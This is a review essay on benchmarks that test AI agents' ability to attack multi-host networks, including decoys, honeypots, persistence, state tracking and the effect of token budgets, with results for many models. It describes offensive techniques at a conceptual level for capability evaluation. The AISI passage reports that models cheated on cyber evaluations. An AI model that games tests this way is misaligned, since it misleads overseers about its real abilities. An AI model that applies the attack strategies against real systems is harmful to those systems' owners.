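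Every model with a score above zero did worse on blended tasks than on single hosts. Harder flaws don't explain this, because the blended tasks reuse 15 of the 17 single-host flaws and repeat three that most human practitioners can exploit. Liu, Huang and colleagues attribute the drop to the harmless hosts, but only two of the seven blended tasks contain any, and both use the same two fully patched applications. The other five tasks each consist of three vulnerable services.

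Harmless services probably explain at most part of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's drop from 41% on single hosts to 26% on the blended tasks. The blended tasks contain 19 flaws, and the published scores are all multiples of one nineteenth, which suggests that agents received credit for each flaw they exploited. If so, Claude's 26% would be five flaws. Even if it exploited none in the two tasks with harmless services, it exploited only five of the 15 in the other tasks, or 33%, which is still below its single-host score.

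The paper's main example has the same problem. Several models could exploit a certain file-upload flaw on its own, but none exploited it in a task called BN_4, where the other two services are also real targets. Liu, Huang and colleagues say that benign hosts surround the target in BN_4, but their task list shows that both other services are vulnerable, and by their own definition BN tasks have no benign hosts.

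Real targets can distract an agent just as harmless ones do. In BN_4 the agent has 150 steps for three flaws, or 50 each, compared with 80 when there is only one flaw. It may also stop after its first success, because it doesn't know how many flaws there are. PACEbench contains two tasks with the same three flaws, one of which adds the two patched applications. Running both tasks many times would measure the effect of harmless services in a small case.

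The chained tasks have the same number of steps as the five tasks without harmless services and use almost the same sets of three flaws. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did about equally well on the blended and chained tasks, but Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 21% on the blended tasks to zero on the chained ones. Having to reach one host through another was apparently a bigger obstacle for the weaker model than having to choose among several hosts.

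The scaffold also affected the size of the fall. Liu, Huang and colleagues ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet in CAI, an existing scaffold, as well as in their own. In CAI it scored about 23% on single hosts and 21% on blended tasks, so there was hardly any fall. CAI's score was 18 points below that of the team's own scaffold on single hosts, but only five points below it on blended tasks.

In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (February 2026), Liu, Yu and colleagues repeated the benchmark in CAI with ten newer models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 59% on single hosts and 37% on blended tasks, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 47% and 16%. GPT-5.2 dropped less, from 41% to 37%. They too identify harmless hosts as a major bottleneck, but they report one score for all the blended tasks, most of which have no harmless hosts. They also write that every model failed all three firewall tasks, while their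 table shows three models earning a third of the points.

A comparison in *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges*, by the cloud-security company Wiz and the AI security company Irregular, is also mostly about competing targets. The companies built ten websites, each with a weakness based on a real incident, and tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on them in mid-to-late 2025. When given one site at a time, all three models solved the same nine challenges. The expected cost per success, including failed runs, was under $1 for six of these challenges and between $1 and $10 for the other three.

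Wiz Research and Irregular then gave the agents the whole domain that hosted the challenges and asked them to find weaknesses anywhere on it. The agents usually found several but no longer solved all nine challenges, and each success cost 2 to 2.5 times as much. The researchers observed that the agents jumped from site to site and tested superficial problems without following up promising leads, whereas a human tester narrowed the search after finding something interesting. The comparison doesn't include the number of runs or a success rate for the wider scope, so the cost ratio is only a rough guide.

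In an investigation of a real incident, an agent made the opposite mistake. The investigators gave it three directories they had found on a company's server, and it made about 500 tool calls on them in an hour without success. A human then searched the server more widely and found the exposed management page in about five minutes. Wiz Research and Irregular suggest that agents rely too heavily on how a task is framed. This agent never looked beyond its three starting points, whereas agents given a wide scope spread their effort too thinly.

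### Decoys in company-like networks

AgentCyberRange, the set of eight ranges that Liu and colleagues published in June 2026, is more like a company network. Of its 156 hosts, 43 belong to an attack chain and 113 (72%) are decoys. The decoys don't count in the score, so they can lower it only by wasting the agent's effort or triggering a defence. The table shows the average share of scored hosts that each agent captured in three attempts.

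| Model | Entry address only | Plus network layout | Plus specific flaws and hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 31.7% | 32.5% | 46.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 15.0% | 10.6% | 30.1% |
| Qwen-3.7-Max | 13.0% | 13.0% | 17.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 12.2% | 10.6% | 16.2% |
| GLM-5.1 | 11.4% | 10.6% | 14.7% |
| Kimi-2.6 | 5.7% | 6.5% | 13.0% |

Across the six models, the mean was 14.8% with the entry address alone, 13.9% with the layout and 23.0% with the hints. These results are consistent with the agents' main difficulty being choosing among hosts, because the layout doesn't distinguish useful hosts from decoys. But the hints also helped in other ways, such as by naming the flaw to exploit.

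Liu and colleagues concluded from failed runs that agents wasted many steps on hosts without an exploitable weakness. The agents often didn't rank hosts as an experienced tester would, by their exposed services, the passwords already in hand and what a captured host might lead to. Their instructions had told them not to divide their effort equally among decoys and real targets. Liu and colleagues don't count the wasted steps, so it isn't clear how much the decoys reduced success. At least some agents had little time to spare. Given only the entry address, GLM-5.1 used an average of 111 of the 120 minutes allowed. GPT-5.5 averaged 85, and in one range it quickly dismissed several dead ends, including an empty data store, before it found the vulnerable entry host.

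In one failed attack, the agents overlooked useful information on a host they already controlled. The intended route was to capture the company's internal wiki server, recover a login, and read the wiki to find credentials for the code repository, where the code would have revealed a weakness in another application. The agents captured the server but didn't search it systematically for credentials, so they never found the rest of the route. No agent completed the chain when given only the entry address, and neither did PentestGPT-V2, a scaffold built for penetration testing. Removing every decoy might not have helped, because the missing information was on the wiki. An agent that moves on to the next scan as soon as it captures a host will miss such routes in a network of any size.

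Comparing the eight ranges can't show how much the decoys matter, because the ranges differ in too many other ways. The number of decoys varies from 10 to 17, but so do the length of the chain, the number of subnets (three to seven), the flaws and the techniques needed to exploit them. Some ranges have antivirus software, some restart hosts during the attack, and some have a simulated defender who reacts to suspicious activity. The range with the shortest chain has 15 decoys, while the range with the fewest decoys has five hosts on its chain, so a difference in success between those two could come from the decoys, the chain length or something else.

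### Honeypots that raise an alarm

Some of the decoys in AgentCyberRange are honeypots. Liu and colleagues report that agents repeatedly triggered them and left warnings in the logs, but give no figures. An agent's score can therefore include hosts it might not have captured if a security team had responded to the first alarm.

Whether an agent falls for a honeypot seems to depend on where the honeypot is placed. In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) tested small, locally run models against a single simulated web service in November 2026. In the first experiment, the service exposed a real access key, and the decoys were a backup file with a fake key and a fake internal interface. In both sessions with decoys, the agent went straight for the real key and took the protected records in six requests without touching a decoy. An agent with a working route has no reason to explore, so a decoy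 beside that route may have no effect on it.

Ghifiardi then put a fake key where the real one had been and repeated the test with an even smaller model. The agent used the fake key in 19 of 20 sessions, and the service cut off its access each time. It took the records in none of the 20 sessions, but it also took none in another 20 sessions in which Ghifiardi removed the real key without adding a fake one. Removing the real key was therefore enough to prevent the theft, and the fake key added a way to detect the attacker.

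Decoys beside the real target can, however, hinder the attacker. According to *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026), a system called Agent-Trap placed trap pages next to a vulnerable one and lowered attack success from 95.8% to 79.2%. A trap can waste the agent's time or trigger a block, so the drop may not come from having more pages to search. Decoys can also mislead legitimate agents. In one of Ghifiardi's trials with several agents, a legitimate agent had the correct key in its instructions but chose the fake one and lost its access.

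## Why do agents lose track of long attacks across many hosts?

Agents can fail in a large network even if it has no distractor hosts. In an attack across several hosts, an agent must remember what it found on one host and notice, perhaps much later, that it is useful on another.

### What a single-host task leaves out

Suppose that in the seven-host network described earlier, the database password is on the web server instead of the application server. The agent finds it at turn 20 and tries to log in to the database, but the firewall blocks connections from the web server to the innermost segment. At turn 120 the agent captures the application server, which can reach the database, and the password would work from there. To log in, the agent must still have the password 100 turns after finding it and know that the firewall caused the earlier failure. If it recorded only that the password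 didn't work, it has no reason to try again.

A single-host task doesn't test how well an agent keeps track of an attack. The agent attacks from the same position throughout, usually needs each password only on the machine where it found it, and probably still can't reach at turn 120 a service it couldn't reach at turn 20. An agent that keeps poor notes could therefore do well on hundreds of such tasks.

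The amount an agent has to keep track of also grows quickly with the number of hosts. An agent with f footholds, c passwords and t targets has f × c × t possible logins. Three footholds, four passwords and five targets give 60 combinations, while 10 footholds, 20 passwords and 50 targets give 10,000. A good attacker tries only a few of them, but to choose well it has to know which hosts each foothold can reach, where each password is likely to work and what it has already ruled out.

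Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Staying on the Attack Path*, describe penetration testing as a partially observable decision problem, in which the attacker never sees the whole network and has to act on scattered observations. A decision may depend on one small fact from dozens of steps earlier, such as the existence of an internal segment. Peng and colleagues report that such facts are easily lost. Some no longer fit in the model's context, and models tend to overlook material in the middle of a long text even when it does fit.

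The scaffold can also lose information. *From Capabilities to Performance*, a 2025 evaluation of penetration-testing agents, found agents repeating commands they had already completed. It distinguishes cases where the model lost earlier context from cases where one part of the scaffold didn't pass its results to another. A better model would not fix the second problem, because it would still not receive the information.

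### Forty networks, with and without Incalmo

Singer, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *On the Feasibility of Using LLMs to Execute Multistage Network Attacks*, tested language models on ten networks of 25 to 50 hosts. They later expanded the set to the 40 networks of MHBench and gave each agent five 75-minute trials per network. The best ordinary scaffold succeeded in three of the 40 networks. With Incalmo, a scaffold they designed for multistage attacks, the same model succeeded in 37.

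Incalmo handles much of the work that an ordinary scaffold leaves to the model. The model chooses from a few high-level tasks, such as scanning a network, moving to another host, searching a host for useful information or copying data out, and software carries them out, so the model doesn't have to write the commands. One component records the hosts, services and passwords found so far and updates the record after every action. Another uses that record to work out possible routes to a given host. The model can consult both at any time, so it doesn't have to remember the network.

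To find out why ordinary scaffolds failed, Singer and colleagues compared the agents' commands with correct attacks they had written by hand. Between 47% and 90% of the commands were irrelevant, meaning they couldn't have advanced the attack even if they had worked. For example, agents tried to guess passwords where guessing was impossible, or attacked services that had no weakness. They also carried out 6% to 41% of tasks wrongly. Such mistakes can lead an agent to abandon the right target, as when a scan with the wrong settings misses a vulnerable host's weakness.

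Singer and colleagues also blame context overload. The model's context held about 54,000 tokens, which was less than leading models could already accept, so the difficulty was probably in picking out the relevant facts.

But many of these agents failed too early to have lost track of a long attack. In the ten-network study, Singer and colleagues examined two networks in detail and found 235 relevant and correct commands, 229 of which only identified hosts. In the network modelled on the Equifax breach, four of the models reached 0.8% of the 246 states that make up a complete attack, or about two states. Finding the two outer web servers could account for both. Much of Incalmo's advantage may therefore come from getting the agent into the network.

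### What happened without parts of Incalmo

In the ten-network study, Singer and colleagues also removed parts of Incalmo to see which ones mattered. They used six models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o.

No model obtained an asset in any network when it had to use 19 simpler actions, such as reading a file or exploiting a particular flaw, instead of the high-level tasks. The models could still consult the route finder and the record of the network, so an accurate memory was not enough on its own.

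When the models kept the high-level tasks but lost access to the record and the route finder, each had at least partial success in one to five fewer networks, or completed fewer of them. This probably understates the record's value, because the software behind the high-level tasks still used it. A model could ask to move to a certain host, and the software would look up a suitable weakness and a foothold from which to exploit it. Neither experiment shows how well a model would do if it had reliable tools but had to remember the network by itself.

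Incalmo also came with attacks that suited the test. It had five working exploits at the time, and the ten networks contained five kinds of flaw in total, apart from exposed passwords. The agent didn't have to research an unfamiliar flaw or write an attack for it. The rise from three successes to 37 is therefore evidence for the combination of tools, records and ready-made attacks, and better state tracking can explain only part of the rise.

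### A scan depends on where it starts

In the three MHBench networks where Incalmo still failed, the planning model didn't account for the fact that a scan can give different results from different positions. A firewall may let hosts in another segment reach only a server's web pages, while hosts in the server's own segment can also reach a vulnerable management service. An agent that scans the server from outside the segment and finds nothing useful should scan it again once it has a foothold inside.

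The one complete failure in the ten-network study had the same cause. The attack required a scan from outside the network to find vulnerable web servers and another from inside to find a vulnerable server that managed the databases. The best models never ran the inside scan and turned to other hosts instead.

An outside record can even make this mistake more likely. If it stores one list of services for each host, the list looks complete after the first scan. To be reliable, it has to store which services on each host are visible from each foothold, which is much more information. Singer and colleagues propose extending the route finder to account for these differences. That change to the tools might fix the failure, although a model that understood networks better wouldn't need it.

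### Did larger networks defeat Incalmo?

One critical asset is enough for success on an MHBench network, so the shortest route to an asset may matter more than the number of hosts. The table lists the networks from the ten-network study. The hop counts are derived from their published layouts and leave out the work of gaining administrator rights.

| Network | Hosts | Hops to the nearest asset | Any asset obtained with Incalmo |
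|---|---|---|---|
| Star, two versions | 25 | 1 | Yes |
| Chain, two versions | 25 | 1 | Yes |
| Dumbbell, two versions | 30 | 2 | Yes |
| Equifax-inspired | 50 | 2 | Yes |
| Colonial Pipeline-inspired | 45 | 3, from a host inside the network | Yes |
| Enterprise A | 30 | 4 | Yes |
| Enterprise B | 40 | 3 | No |

Host count doesn't predict success. The largest network was among the easiest. All six models obtained at least one of its assets, and four obtained all 48. An attack on it needs only two hops, one to a web server that holds the database passwords and one to any of the databases.

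Success does not track the number of tasks either. The 50-host network has 246 attack states, but most of them must come from repeating the same few steps on 48 databases. The published task counts are also inconsistent, since Singer and colleagues give a range of 5 to 104 tasks for the MHBench networks but also write that this one requires 246.

The failure in Enterprise B fits better with a long route and a misleading first scan. One failure is weak evidence, though, and the descriptions of the two Enterprise networks conflict. The account of the failure mentions a vulnerable database-management server, which the detailed layouts place in Enterprise A. If the names were swapped, the network where every model failed had 30 hosts and the longest route of the ten networks. Either way, it was smaller than the two networks based on real breaches.

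Obtaining every asset is a better test of state tracking, because the agent has to remember which hosts it has finished with and which remain. At least one model obtained every asset in five of the ten networks. In four others, the models obtained some assets but never all of them, often because they stopped after the first one. The route finder could have shown them more if they had consulted it before stopping. Full success was also unreliable. Claude 3.5 Haiku achieved it in all five trials on the Colonial Pipeline-inspired network and Gemini 1.5 Pro in four of five on the Equifax-inspired one, but no other model came close to those rates on any network.

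### Keeping access to several hosts

Breaking in was the main obstacle for many agents on MHBench, so a test that starts after the break-in shows more clearly how they handle several hosts. In *CyberPersistBench*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) gave agents limited access to a captured host and asked them to set up access that would survive events such as a restart or the loss of the original login. The benchmark has 203 single-host tasks and 65 multi-host tasks, in which the agent starts on one host and has to set up lasting access on others that it can't contact directly. A task counts as a success if any of three attempts succeeds.

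| Model | Single-host success | Multi-host: reached at least one target | Multi-host: reached all targets | Multi-host success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.4% | 64.6% | 33.8% | 29.2% |
| GLM-5.2 | 31.5% | 67.7% | 33.8% | 27.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40.4% | 50.8% | 33.8% | 18.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 37.9% | 67.7% | 23.1% | 16.9% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 27.6% | 38.5% | 15.4% | 10.8% |

Many agents reached one target but not the rest. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.2 each reached at least one target in 44 tasks, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro reached every target in only 15 of those tasks and GLM-5.2 in 22. Claude Sonnet 5 was the best at continuing. It reached every target in 22 of the 33 tasks where it reached at least one, but then failed to set up lasting access in ten of those 22. The models would have ranked very differently if the test had stopped at the first target.

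Every model had a lower success rate on multi-host tasks, but the gap ranged from 4 points for GLM-5.2 to 22 for Claude Sonnet 5. The gap can't be attributed to the number of hosts alone, because the two sets contain different tasks. Agents also had a limit of 40 turns in both sets, so they had fewer turns per host in the multi-host tasks.

The way the hosts were connected affected the models differently. In 40 tasks, the agent describes the setup it wants to a central management service, which applies it to the target hosts. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 40.0% of these and GLM-5.2 in 22.5%. In another 15 tasks, the agent has to work through a chain of relays and carry a proof of each step to the next. GLM-5.2 did better on these, with 46.7% against 13.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but that difference rests on only seven successes against two. Over all 65 tasks, the two models were only one success apart.

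A successful run by GLM-5.2 shows the kind of detail an agent must keep track of. The agent had to prepare a separate package for each of two targets, with a different version number in each, and deploy them in order, so copying what had worked on the first host would have failed on the second. It first submitted the wrong proof for the second target, but corrected it and completed the task.

### Forgetting and compounding errors

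An agent that fails late in a long task may have forgotten something, or it may have made an early mistake and built on it. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, separated these explanations with a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. They gave a model a list of words, each paired with a number. Each turn, the model received one of the words and had to add its number to a running total.

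If a model gets each step right with probability p and never corrects a mistake, it completes t steps without error with probability pᵗ. The number of steps it can complete with probability s is therefore

H = ln(s) / ln(p).

A small improvement in per-step accuracy can make a much longer task possible. A model that is 99% accurate per step has a 50% chance of completing about 69 steps, while one that is 99.9% accurate has the same chance of completing about 693. This calculation assumes that accuracy stays constant, but Sinha and colleagues found that it falls as the task goes on. Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first step, but by turn 15 more than half of its runs contained an error.

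To find out why accuracy declined, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the model's earlier answers. When all the answers in the history were correct, any remaining decline had to come from the length of the text. Smaller models still got worse, but very large ones such as DeepSeek-V3 remained almost perfect at turn 100. When the researchers inserted wrong answers instead, even the large models made more mistakes, and accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose. A model apparently becomes more likely to make new errors when its history contains its own earlier ones. Increasing model size didn't fix this, but Qwen3 models trained to reason before they answer were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

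An attack differs from this task. A failed login isn't an error if it shows the agent where a password doesn't work, and the agent can often retry a failed step. But an agent that wrongly records a host as harmless may never return to it. None of these studies tested whether a history full of failed attacks affects a model in the same way as a history of wrong sums.

Removing the history reduced the problem for models that didn't reason before answering. This may be one reason TermiAgent did better when it gave the model only the notes on its current line of attack. *LEAD* (2026) tested models on long puzzles, giving them the solution strategy in advance, and found that they need to divide the work into smaller parts to remain reliable. Incalmo's high-level tasks divide a network attack in this way.

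Agents can also fail to use information that is still available to them. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents on tasks unrelated to hacking. The original error typically occurred about a fifth of the way through a run. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. Simply storing more information would not have helped in those runs, which were about 60 of the 95. These figures are approximate because an AI model read the records and assigned the causes. Restoring the agent's earlier state would have been enough in only 35 runs, largely because the agent would often have followed the same faulty plan again.

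No memory system can return passwords that an agent never found, such as those on the company wiki in AgentCyberRange.

### A limit of the model or of its tools?

One argument that tools are the main limit is that MHBench successes rose from three to 37 without any change of model. In the ten-network study, small models with Incalmo also outperformed larger models without it in nine of the networks. *Thinking in Graphs* (2026), which presents a scaffold that stores an attack as a graph, traces the same idea through PentestGPT, Incalmo and other systems and concludes that "state must live outside the model".

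The Incalmo experiments don't fully support this conclusion. Incalmo's record of the network was useless without the high-level tasks, which also supplied working attacks. The experiments show that good tools can make up for many of a model's weaknesses, but not that forgetting was the main one. The remaining failures were in planning, since the model had the means to scan from a new position but did not infer that it should.

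Lovelace, Berryman and colleagues (2026), in *Big Enough to Break Out*, tested memory more directly. They gave two versions of PentestGPT a record of what the agent had already examined. The older version ran on Kimi K2.5, with a person entering the commands it proposed, and the newer one ran by itself on Claude Opus 4.8. Neither solved more machines with the added memory, and the older version took nearly three times as long to reason in each cycle.

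The newer version had already solved all three test machines, so its success rate had no room to improve. The older version is more informative, because it never finished two of the machines. In the stalled runs that Lovelace and colleagues could review, the agent had the evidence it needed but never turned it into a specific plan of attack. The original 2024 evaluation of PentestGPT found that lost context was the most common cause of failure. Planning may have become a bigger obstacle than lost context as models improved, although the two evaluations also used different targets.

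Wang, Zhang and colleagues obtained a similar result with a component that suggests the agent's next moves. It reduced the number of rounds in successful attacks by about a third on medium tasks and by almost half on hard ones, but it didn't change which tasks the agent solved. Using fewer rounds could still help a longer attack finish within its budget.

Both experiments provide little evidence about memory across a network, because Lovelace and colleagues used single machines as targets and Wang, Zhang and colleagues used web challenges. None of the agents had to keep a password from one host for 100 turns and recognise that it would work on another, the kind of task where an outside record should help most.

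## Do stronger models and larger budgets remove the decline?

Newer models outperform many of those whose failures the previous sections described. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested successive models on The Last Ones, a 32-step corporate range it built, so results can be compared across model generations. AISI estimates that a human expert would take about 20 hours to complete the attack. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) reports that the range has about 20 hosts in four subnets. The agent starts with access to the network, and the standard limit is 100 million tokens per run.

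### Completed attacks since April 2026

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was the first model to finish the range. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the model finished it twice as often. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reproduces AISI's results for Mythos 5. The figure for Claude Opus 5 comes from *It was in the system card*, an onyxdigital blog post that quotes Anthropic's documentation for that model.

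| Model | Results published | Finished, out of 10 runs | Average steps, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 0 | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | April 2026 | 3 | 22 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 | not given |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 | not given |
| Claude Mythos 5 | June 2026 | 6 | not given |
| Kimi-K3 | July 2026 | 1 | 17 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 8 | not given |

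Ten runs give a rough estimate of a success rate. The 95% confidence interval is 7% to 65% for three successes and 44% to 97% for eight. The rise from zero to eight is too large to be luck, but ten runs are too few to rank the models that finished six or eight times. AISI also reported on its blog in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A count of finished runs may therefore include some in which the model cheated, unless the evaluators removed them.

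### What an average step count hides

Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps per run, but its three finished runs account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps it completed in total. The other seven runs completed the remaining 124, or about 18 each, only slightly more than Opus 4.6 averaged. Most of the improvement in the average therefore came from the finished runs. By the same calculation, Kimi-K3's nine unfinished runs averaged about 15 steps.

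The average number of steps completed and the number of finished runs together give some indication of where attacks fail. If a run had the same chance p of completing each step and ended at its first failure, the share of runs that finish would be p³², and the average number of steps completed would be p + p² + … + p³². A model that finished 30% of its runs would then have a p of about 0.963 and complete 18 steps on average, and its unfinished runs would stop after about 12. Mythos Preview's unfinished runs got about six steps further. Under the same assumption, a model that averaged 16 steps, as Opus 4.6 did, would finish about 22% of its runs, but Opus 4.6 finished none.

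Both comparisons suggest that the risk is concentrated in some hard steps well into the attack rather than spread evenly along it. The evidence is thin, since each model had ten runs and some runs may have stopped late because they ran out of tokens. CAISI reports that the leading US models averaged 28.5 steps by July, and the two best completion rates were six and seven out of ten. If these figures describe the same models, their unfinished runs averaged about 22 steps. Stronger models thus seem to finish more often and to get further when they fail.

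An average can even rank a model below one that reaches the furthest step less often. AISI found this on Doing Life, a range similar to The Last Ones but with basic defences and 23 steps. By June 2026 no model had got past step 21. Mythos 5 reached that step more consistently than any other model, yet Mythos Preview completed slightly more steps on average. A hypothetical model that reaches step 21 in six of ten runs and stops at step 8 in the other four averages 15.8 steps. Another that reaches step 21 in three runs and stops at step 15 in the other seven averages 16.8, although it reaches step 21 half as often.

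Models don't all stop at the same step. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares how far several models get through The Last Ones. GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model and kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, where it stalled. AISI cautions that it's unclear from a progress curve like this whether the model lacked the skill for the next step or couldn't sustain a long plan.

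One comparison favours the second explanation. On AISI's shorter tasks, which each test one hacking skill, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6. On The Last Ones, a long attack across several hosts, it got only as far as the older Opus 4.5. AISI treats this as weaker evidence than the results on the shorter tasks, because it has few ranges and a single step that GLM-5.2 happened not to know how to do could produce the same result.

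### An industrial range and two hardened ones

Cooling Tower simulates an attack on an industrial control system. The first version of Mythos Preview never completed it, but it got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the network, so its failure is weak evidence about whether it could attack industrial equipment. The newer version finished three of ten attempts. Mythos 5 finished none, although it had matched the newer version on The Last Ones. It completed two milestones involving industrial equipment and missed the other five. With so few attempts, the difference between the newer Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 may be luck, and AISI draws no strong conclusion from it.

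Doing Life has antivirus software on every host, requires computers to sign network traffic to prevent tampering, and disables older, less secure protocols. These defences mattered more than the number of steps. Doing Life has nine fewer steps than The Last Ones, but in June 2026 Mythos 5 finished The Last Ones in six of ten runs and never finished Doing Life. The steps may differ in size between the two ranges, so the comparison is approximate.

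AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, represents a company doing sensitive research, with separate account-management systems for its corporate, administrative and research networks. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists protections including a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic and automated protection on the hosts. AISI did not build an attack path into the range. The agent was told to gain administrative control of the research network and received no further guidance.

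According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI spent five months building Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. On 1 December 2026, AISI announced that two OpenAI models had solved it. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in 11 of 12, with the remaining run cut short by an unrelated technical fault. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

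| Range | What makes it difficult | Best published result |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | 32 steps, about 20 hosts, weak security | 8 of 10 runs (Claude Opus 5) |
| Cooling Tower | Industrial control system behind an IT network | 3 of 10 runs (newer Mythos Preview) |
| Doing Life | 23 steps, basic defences | Step 21, in June 2026 |
| Zero Energy | Stronger defences, no planted path | 12 of 12 runs (GPT-6.2 Astra) |

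AI agents have solved The Last Ones, Cooling Tower and Zero Energy, but only Zero Energy in every completed run. The result for Doing Life predates the GPT-6 models, so it is weak evidence about whether they could finish it.

Zero Energy provides less evidence about long paths than its defences suggest. A misconfigured router in the range let the agent make its connections appear to come from inside the network. Help Net Security explains that the agent could then reach protected internal services without first capturing the outer hosts. The attack was therefore shorter than AISI had intended. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes AISI as saying that it did not intentionally place the routes the models found, so the length of the rest of the path is unknown. The network is also small and lacks the leftover systems that a real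 company accumulates, so it has few of the distractions that might slow an agent.

The new models' advantage on Zero Energy may have come more from research skill than from endurance. They formed hypotheses about the defended services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI hadn't seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* supports this interpretation, reporting that GPT-6 Astra found and exploited several previously unknown flaws that GPT-5.6 Sol did not identify. A model that can't find a way through a particular service will fail there however long the path is.

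AISI plans to separate the two parts of the attack by giving the next version of Zero Energy one starting position outside the network and another inside, according to Mathur in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

System cards don't always include a test on a network range. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists four tests of cyber capability, all of which involve finding or exploiting software flaws instead. Mythos 5.1 met or exceeded Mythos 5 across Anthropic's tests, but these results don't show how much further it would get through a network.

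### What extra budget buys

In a network with many distractor hosts, a larger budget allows a longer search. In the earlier example with 47 distractors, an agent with 300 turns succeeded only 52% of the time. With 530 turns, it could spend ten on every distractor and still have the 60 it needed for the attack, so it would always succeed. The required budget grows linearly with the number of distractors, as long as the agent needs the same number of turns to rule out each one.

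On a long path, a larger budget lets an agent retry failed hops. Suppose an agent has a 60% chance of completing any hop in one attempt. With one attempt per hop, it would complete a ten-hop path in 0.6% of runs. If it could try each hop up to five times, its chance per hop would be 1 − 0.4⁵, or about 99%, and it would complete the path in 90% of runs. This calculation holds only if the attempts are independent and a failed one does no lasting harm. Extra attempts don't help an agent that lacks the necessary skill, and on a monitored network each one may raise an alarm.

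AISI's measurements fit the idea that longer attacks need larger budgets. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model finished The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. For 78 hacking tasks and 211 software-engineering tasks, AISI also compared the time a skilled human would need with the fewest tokens any agent used to succeed. The token count rose roughly as the human time to the power of 0.7 to 1.0. At that rate, a task that takes a human twice as long needs about 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens.

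Those figures describe the lowest-budget successful run, and reliable success takes a larger budget. When AISI raised one recent model's budget twentyfold, from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the length of hacking task it could complete 80% of the time rose about sixfold, from about 40 minutes to about four hours. AISI measured this on self-contained tasks, not on networks.

The price of a long run is unlikely to deter a serious attacker. According to AISI, a 100-million-token run on a range costs about $85 with Opus 4.6 and $46 with GLM-5.2. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73 million tokens and cost $168.

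The returns nevertheless diminish, because each similar gain requires multiplying the budget again. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with Irregular, gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 points per doubling of the token budget. At the same rate, raising its success from 30% to 60% would take roughly 2.4 billion tokens per run, which would cost about $2,000 at Opus 4.6's price.

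### Where more budget stops helping

On The Last Ones, Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached 100 million tokens. Older models usually levelled off much sooner, which AISI attributes to trouble keeping track of the task, recovering from failures and planning far ahead. Newer models can make use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators typically allowed.

But a model can keep using tokens without getting closer to its goal. AISI and Irregular divided the total cost of all attempts by the number of successes. On difficult tasks, this cost per success fell at first as they raised the budget, because more runs had time to finish, then rose. They attribute the rise to runs in which the agent had already made a fatal mistake, followed a dead end or met a problem it couldn't solve with any budget.

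Models differ greatly in when their progress slows. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that on Cybench, a set of standalone hacking challenges, most models had solved nearly all the challenges they would solve within about 50 tool calls, while DeepSeek v4 Flash was still solving more after 800. In *CyberGym-E2E* (2026), which uses single-target tasks, doubling the time limit from 30 to 60 minutes raised success substantially, and another 30 minutes added less. RangeBench's one-hour limit would therefore be fairly generous for a single target, but its agents had to capture three hosts in that time.

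Starting again can work better than continuing. *CyberGym-E2E* also reports that success rose by 5 to 7 percentage points when agents retried failed tasks in a fresh context containing only the main lessons from the first attempt. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) finds a similar limit on long runs outside hacking. When an agent's history no longer fits in its context, the scaffold summarizes it and the agent continues from the summary. After the first few summaries, extra tokens helped no more than independent new attempts would have. On one packing puzzle with a budget of 100 million tokens, three sessions beat both a single long session and ten short ones.

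If the same held for network attacks, a larger budget would compensate much less for a long path. An agent that retries a failed hop keeps the hosts it has already captured, whereas a new attempt begins at the entry host. In the example with ten hops and a 60% chance of success at each, an agent that had to start over after every failure would need about 165 runs, on average, to succeed once. A scaffold could avoid most of this repetition by passing the agent's footholds, passwords and record of the network to the next session. The agent would then have a fresh context and keep its earlier progress, but only if the record was accurate.

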